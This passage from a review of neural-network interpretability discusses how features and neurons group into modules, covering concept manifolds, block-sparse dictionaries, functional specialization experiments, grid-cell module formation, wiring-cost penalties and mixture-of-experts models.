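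Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, automated much of the grouping for a biology textbook. They kept features that were more typical of this book than of history and geology textbooks, and linked those that appeared in the same sentences. Features for the same chapter ended up in nearby regions of the resulting graph. This is partly due to the selection method, because one way a feature could make the first shortlist was to be concentrated in particular chapters. For single sentences, the program merges related features into supernodes so that a person can read the graph. Supernodes can serve that purpose without being parts of the model.

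The groups also depend on the measure of similarity. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) described each of 2,048 GPT-2 features by a graph of the tokens that occur near its activity. They sorted the features into ten clusters and checked how often a feature had the most common token type, such as letters or punctuation, in its cluster. A plain count of tokens scored highest at 0.854, compared with 0.760 for the graphs and 0.754 for directions.

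Putting all 2,048 features in one cluster would probably have scored about the same as clustering by direction. Clustering by direction produced no cluster dominated by letters, and its score for punctuation and other symbols was also 0.754, which suggests that about three quarters of the features had the "symbolic" label. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues report that their clusters are stable across random seeds, but they varied only the seeds for the clustering program and used a single dictionary throughout.

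### Several features on one curve

The circle example also suggests a different kind of group. Days of the week, years and temperatures vary along a scale, and a model may represent such a quantity as a curve or curved surface, which researchers call a concept manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports such curves for several quantities in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the model's activity along the curve from Wednesday towards Thursday changed its predictions smoothly, which is some evidence that the model uses the curve.

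A dictionary could represent a manifold compactly, with a few features that span the space it lies in and are all active together. It could also tile the manifold, with each feature covering one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of five designs and found a mixture of the two, in which many partly redundant features cover overlapping stretches. On the manifold for calendar years, some features covered a decade, while others responded to the last digit and so were active for one year in every ten. These features represent the year only in combination.

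Features that tile a manifold can be hard to group by co-activity, because a "Tuesday" feature and a "Friday" feature are seldom active on the same token. Bhalla and colleagues use a model from physics, the Ising model, that can detect avoidance as well as agreement:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The number hᵢ accounts for how common the feature is, and Jᵢⱼ for the direct relation between features i and j, given all the others. A strongly positive J means two features tend to be active together, and a strongly negative J means they tend not to be. Either can indicate that they belong to the same manifold.

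In a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, J separated the three groups clearly, but the angles between the features' directions did not. This seems to conflict with the match between lobes and directions, but the two studies looked at different scales. Li and colleagues grouped thousands of features by the kind of document they appear in, while Bhalla and colleagues grouped a few features by how they divide up one variable. Directions could carry information about the topic of a text but little about which features share a manifold.

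Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why features change between training runs, since many different tilings can cover the same curve. The argument is plausible and fits Gerasimov and colleagues' results, but those results concern one large subspace rather than particular manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues also warn that recovering manifolds from an existing dictionary is unreliable, because features with mixed selectivity obscure the pattern.

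A more direct approach is to build the groups into the dictionary. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained block-sparse dictionaries, whose basic items are small blocks of directions. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but an active block can use its directions in any combination. The block's overall strength indicates whether a concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which version of it, such as a curve at a particular orientation.

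Fel and colleagues compared block sizes by how many bits it takes to describe the activity of DINOv3, an image model, to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Choosing 10 active blocks from 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, the equivalent choice in an ordinary dictionary is 30 features from 3,000, which takes about 239 bits. But the larger an active block is, the more numbers it takes to describe its position. The shortest descriptions came from blocks of two to four directions. When the researchers allowed 16 directions per block, the average block still effectively used only about three.

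This justifies a group size better than an analyst's choice would, and it resembles Dennett's standard for a real pattern. But it compares sizes for the dictionary as a whole, so it doesn't show that each block is a genuine part. On artificial data made of known manifolds, block-sparse dictionaries recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each manifold, against 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. That test favours blocks, because the data were built with the structure that block-sparse dictionaries are designed to capture.

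Fel and colleagues also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Each feature in an ordinary dictionary responds to a narrow range of orientations, as those neurons do. A single block covered the full 360 degrees, with nearby orientations at nearby positions. The earlier account of this circuit had already treated the detectors as one family, and the block gives a reason to do so without having to decide where one detector's range ends and the next begins.

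A block of about three directions is hardly larger than a single feature, though, while one of Li and colleagues' lobes contains thousands of features. The evidence for blocks may therefore show that a feature can have more than one dimension. If so, researchers would still have to find out whether such features form larger parts.

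## Why specialization forms in some networks and not in others

A group of neurons or features is more credible as a unit if there is a reason for it to form. In an artificial network, researchers can test a proposed reason directly by changing the condition that is supposed to cause specialization, retraining the network and checking whether specialization still forms.

### Faces and objects

The simplest proposal is that a network specializes because it has to learn different tasks. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to tell faces apart, to categorize objects, or to do both. Networks trained on only one task did poorly on the other, so the two tasks evidently need different features. Networks trained on both developed largely separate systems. Disabling the filters that mattered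 most for one task did much less harm to the other. The systems separated in the later layers, while the early layers served both tasks.

In the MIT News article *An optimized solution for face recognition*, Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said that the brain has a separate face system "because that is what an optimized solution looks like". Her claim goes further than the experiment, which shows that training found a divided solution but not that an undivided one would do worse.

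A preference for faces also does not by itself show that training caused the specialization. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, found face-selective neurons in an untrained AlexNet with randomly permuted weights. The lesions are better evidence, because an untrained network cannot recognize faces and so has no such ability for a lesion to impair.

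### Two modules with a few connections between them

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built structural modules into neural networks and asked whether training would give the modules separate functions.

The network had two modules of 25 neurons, with dense connections inside each module. Each module received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognize its own digit alone and needed only one bit of information from the other module, indicating whether the other digit was odd or even.

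There are 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction between the modules. Béna and Goodman kept a fraction p of them, which determines the structural modularity Q:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

They measured specialization in three ways:

- For probing, they froze the trained network and trained a new classifier to identify each digit from one module's activity.
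- For ablation, they trained a classifier on the activity of both modules, silenced one module and recorded how much worse the classifier did on each digit.
- For correlation, they held one digit constant, varied the other and checked how similar the module's activity remained.

Each score is rescaled so that 0 means no relation to a digit and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose a probe of the first module identifies the first digit 91% of the time and the second 19% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.1, a difference of 0.8. If the second module shows the reverse, its difference is −0.8. The network's specialization is half the gap between the two modules' differences, which is 0.8.

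On all three measures, specialization was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and it rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. The table helps to explain why. A network with a Q of 0.4 looks very modular by the standards of graph theory, but it still has 69 connections between its modules in each direction, far more than it needs for a task that requires only one bit to cross.

However, all three measures record what information a module's activity contains without testing what the module contributes to the original task. The network may not use that information, as with Saha and colleagues' motion direction. A module that receives the other digit's identity but does not use it could still count as unspecialized. In an earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman noted that a retrained readout could identify digits very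 well even from random, untrained recurrent weights, so they added a five-neuron bottleneck to limit this. The experiments therefore show clearly that information spreads between structural modules, but less clearly that both modules do both jobs.

### Scarce resources and separable inputs

Béna and Goodman found that specialization was strongest when resources were scarce, but which resource mattered depended on the architecture. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between the modules was the main factor. When both modules saw both digits, the number of neurons mattered more, because a module specialized only when it was too small to recognize both digits by itself. A narrow bottleneck before the output also increased specialization.

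Giving each module its own output reduced specialization. In that design, the more confident module determined the answer, and often one module made most of the decisions while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is arguably also a division of labour, though their measures don't detect it.

Specialization also required separable inputs. It fell as the two digits were made more likely to be equal, and it increased when the two modules had to recognize different sets of letters. Part of the fall could come from the measure. If the digits are equal 55% of the time, a probe on a module that contains information only about its own digit can still identify the other digit 55% of the time, provided that the probe is tested on pairs that are equal equally often. The module's measured specialization would then be 0.5 instead of 1, even if no information had passed between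 the modules.

Specialization also changed within a single trial. With constant images and many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images, each moment brought new information, and specialization kept falling. When one digit appeared first, both modules began to represent it, and the second module switched to its own digit once that appeared. Whether these modules seem specialized can therefore depend on when in the trial someone measures them.

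In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out more exactly which inputs are separable. Their theory covers networks that keep total activity low and whose neurons, like real ones, can't have negative activity. In these networks, separability depends on whether the input variables cover their full range of combinations, not on whether they are statistically independent.

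A small example shows why. Two neurons have to store two numbers, x and y, each of which ranges from −1 to 1 and averages zero. The energy cost is the average of the squared activities. With separate neurons, the activities are:

n₁ = x + 1 and n₂ = y + 1

With mixed neurons, they are:

n₁ = (x + y)/√2 + c and n₂ = (x − y)/√2 + c

The constants prevent negative activity. In both cases, the penalty is the average of x² + y² plus the squares of the two constants, so the code that needs smaller constants has the lower penalty.

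| Combinations of x and y that occur | Cost of the constants, separate neurons | Cost of the constants, mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, including both at −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Only those where the sizes of x and y add up to 1 or less | 1 + 1 = 2 | ½ + ½ = 1 |

Specialized neurons use less energy than mixed ones if every combination of extreme x and y values sometimes occurs, even if x and y are correlated. If the extremes never coincide, mixed neurons use less. Dorrell and colleagues confirmed predictions from their theory in non-linear feedforward and recurrent networks. They also used it to explain why some experiments on the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, found separate neurons for place and reward while others found mixed ones.

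Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, report that groups of specialized neurons form to support context-dependent behaviour only if the input is low-dimensional. This may be because, as in the XOR example, a readout can solve the task directly if the input already includes mixed neurons such as m, so less new structure has to form during training. They also describe conditions in which specialization takes the form of subspaces at right angles to one another instead of groups of neurons.

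Even a task with two independent parts doesn't guarantee specialization. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025), recurrent networks trained to remember two unrelated signals developed mixed selectivity. They separated the signals only after the researchers penalized information shared between two groups of neurons during training. The mixed and separated networks performed comparably, which is a reason to doubt that specialization is always optimal.

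### Sharp borders from smooth gradients

These experiments show when specialization forms, but most don't show how a border could arise without being built in. Grid cells are a good case for studying this. Each of these neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex fires at many places in an animal's surroundings, which together form a triangular grid. The grid spacing increases in jumps along the length of this region, although many other properties of the cells change smoothly.

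Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, explain the jumps by a mechanism they call peak selection. It works as follows:

1. Neurons on a sheet interact with their neighbours, mostly by inhibiting them. Starting from uniform activity, small ripples grow, and the ripples whose spacing grows fastest take over. The winning spacing depends on how far the interactions reach.
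2. If this reach increases smoothly along the sheet, so does the winning spacing. There are no modules yet.
3. A second interaction, also local but slightly longer, has the same reach d everywhere. In the simplest case, it favours spacings of d/2, d/3, d/4 and so on over those in between.
4. The two effects add up. At each place, the smoothly changing interaction selects roughly the nearest of the favoured spacings. The spacing therefore stays constant for a stretch and then jumps.

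Here is an invented example in which d is 120, so the favoured spacings include 60, 40 and 30:

| Place along the sheet | Spacing from the changing interaction alone | Spacing with both interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 60 |
| 2 | 52 | 60 |
| 3 | 46 | 40 |
| 4 | 41 | 40 |
| 5 | 36 | 40 |
| 6 | 33 | 30 |

The fixed interaction contributes a row of narrow peaks, F(k), to the growth rates, where k is the number of ripples per unit of length. The changing interaction contributes a broad peak, G(k; n), which shifts with place n. The fastest-growing pattern at each place has the k that maximizes F(k) + G(k; n). As the broad peak shifts, this k stays at one narrow peak and then jumps to the next.

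No gene or engineer has to specify where the borders between modules go. The number of modules also doesn't depend on the size of the sheet. In simulations with sheets of length 3,000, 5,000 and 8,000, the same number of modules formed, and the modules were larger in larger sheets.

The modules also work independently. When Khona and colleagues silenced one for 50 milliseconds, the others continued undisturbed, and the silenced one recovered almost immediately. But the connections are as continuous across a border as inside a module, so a program that looked for structural modules would find no gap in the wiring at these borders, even though they are real borders in the activity, unlike those of hypercolumns.

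In the simplest case, the theory predicts that the ratios between successive spacings should be 3/2, 4/3 and 5/4, or 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25. In one animal, the measured spacings were 98.4, 65.0, 48.4 and 38.8 cm, which give ratios of 1.51, 1.34 and 1.25. The match is close but covers only three ratios, and Khona and colleagues chose the formula's one adjustable number to fit them. They report that other datasets also match.

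Other mechanisms are possible. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules*, from 2019, starts with 12 separate networks along the same axis and couples them. Khona and colleagues argue that a disturbance in one module of a stacked model like this would spread to later modules, whereas in their own model it would stay local. Silencing a module in a living animal could therefore help to decide between the two models.

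Peak selection is evidence that units with sharp boundaries can form without being specified in advance, but Khona and colleagues set the connections by hand, so it isn't evidence that training produces such units. They note that models that learn their connections seldom develop several grid modules, and *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) describes another network that developed only one. Peak selection also needs a property that changes smoothly along a spatial axis, and an ordinary layer of artificial neurons has no such axis.

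### The cost of long connections

Some researchers give artificial networks a spatial layout on purpose. Brains have to build and maintain their connections, and long ones cost more, so neighbouring neurons might specialize together to save wiring. Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in *Seeing Is Believing* (2023), tests this idea by assigning each neuron a position and adding a penalty to the loss:

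loss = prediction error + λ Σ dᵢⱼ|wᵢⱼ|

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ sets the penalty's strength. During training, many long connections shrink to nearly zero, and the remaining connections form short-range groups visible in a diagram. When a task consists of two calculations with separate inputs, the network tends to divide into two parts.

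Training with the penalty alone can get stuck. Suppose neuron A is at position 10 but depends on an input at position 0, and neuron B is at position 0 but depends on an input at position 10. With weights of 1, the two connections add 20 to the penalty. Swapping the neurons' positions would reduce this to 0 without changing the network's answers. But training adjusts weights gradually, so it would first have to weaken connections that the network needs. Liu, Gan and Tegmark therefore let the program swap neurons during training.

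Swapping neurons does not create modules by itself, because it changes only where the neurons are, not how they connect. It makes existing groups visible, while removing long connections can create new ones.

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) applied a similar penalty to recurrent networks of 100 neurons arranged in a three-dimensional box. The penalty multiplied each connection's strength, length and communicability, which reflects how easily signals can travel between the two neurons along all the paths in the network. The trained networks were more modular than networks trained with a penalty that ignored distance. Neurons with related functions tended to be close together, but many still had mixed selectivity.

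Béna and Goodman point out that both methods needed something besides wiring cost, swaps in one case and communicability in the other, so it is uncertain whether wiring cost alone is enough. It can't explain specialization in ordinary language models, because their neurons have no positions and the wiring cost is therefore the same for every connection.

### Does specialization save energy?

Another explanation is that specialization reduces the energy that neurons use when they are active. The brain accounts for roughly 20% of the human body's energy use. If each kind of task has its own neurons, only a small fraction of them need to be active at any time.

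Han and colleagues argue that their language models are evidence against the idea that specialization requires pressure to limit neural activity. Partly separate domains formed in these models even though nothing in the loss penalizes the number of active neurons, and running the model takes about the same amount of computation whether a neuron's activation is large or zero.

One proposal is that the real cause of specialization is interference between abilities. When a model has to parse a sentence and reason about its content at the same time, overlapping representations could corrupt one another. And when two abilities share neurons, training that improves one may damage the other. A single task may combine several abilities, as when predicting a word near the end of a detective novel requires logic, an understanding of motives and some physics.

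The first kind of interference fits well with Han and colleagues' finding that language was the most clearly separate domain. Almost every task given to a language model involves language, so language has the most opportunities to interfere with other abilities. But they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and didn't test it. They studied finished models, so they couldn't vary the amount of interference during training.

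Their argument that energy isn't a necessary cause is sound, but it doesn't show that specialization arises from task performance alone. Language models have other limited resources, such as the fixed number of neurons in each layer, and superposition suggests that they have more features to store than neurons. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, a shortage of neurons was enough to produce specialization when both modules saw both digits. Han and colleagues' models are far larger, but they also have far more to learn, so neurons could still be scarce.

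Training usually includes regularization, most often weight decay, which acts like a penalty on the squares of the weights. This penalty doesn't necessarily favour specialization. If two neurons carry the same information, reading it from one with a weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while reading it from both with weights of 0.5 gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Weight decay therefore favours reading from both neurons in this case. Other penalties can have the opposite effect, as in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*.

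The energy explanation has the same difficulty. In the example with x and y, the same energy cost favours specialized neurons for one range of inputs and mixed neurons for another. Network details unrelated to the tasks also affect whether specialization forms, as the activation function did in Yang and colleagues' recurrent networks.

A better test would train the same language model several times with different widths, penalties and activation functions, then repeat Han and colleagues' ablations on each version. If the domains stayed equally separate in every version, the case for interference between tasks would be much stronger.

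### Modules that engineers build in

In some networks, the borders between parts come from the people who designed them. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is:

y = Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for most experts. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and uses two per token, only 1/32 of the experts' parameters are active for each token. Han and colleagues note that engineers adopted this design largely for efficiency.

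Other models go further and assign a function to each expert. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2026) trains experts to specialize like human brain networks. According to Han and colleagues, this preserved reasoning performance and made the model easier to interpret and steer.

| Network | What sets the borders | What sets the functions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Training, if there are borders | Training |
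| Béna and Goodman's two modules | The designer | Training |
| Mixture of experts | The designer | Training, including that of the router |
| Assigned cognitive experts | The designer | The designer's choice of domains, followed by training |

Models with assigned experts show that a network can be divided by cognitive domain and still perform well, but they can't show that an ordinary network is divided the same way. Networks in which only the boundaries between parts are fixed are more informative, because researchers can see which functions each part takes on during training. In AlexNet, for example, colour processing repeatedly ended up in one branch, probably through the feedback loop that Voss and colleagues describe.

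However, an expert isn't necessarily a functional module, since Béna and Goodman found that structural borders don't guarantee separate functions. Designers also commonly add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly among the experts, which could split one function between two experts or combine two functions in one. Lesion results also need careful interpretation. If the router never sends arithmetic to an expert, removing that expert can't affect arithmetic, so a double dissociation may largely reflect how the router assigns tokens.

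Researchers could use these models to test methods for finding modules, because the borders between the experts are known. They could shuffle the neurons, hide which expert each one belongs to, and see whether a clustering program recovers the experts. Failure would be strong evidence against the program, but success would be weaker evidence in its favor, because any borders in an ordinary network are probably much less sharp.
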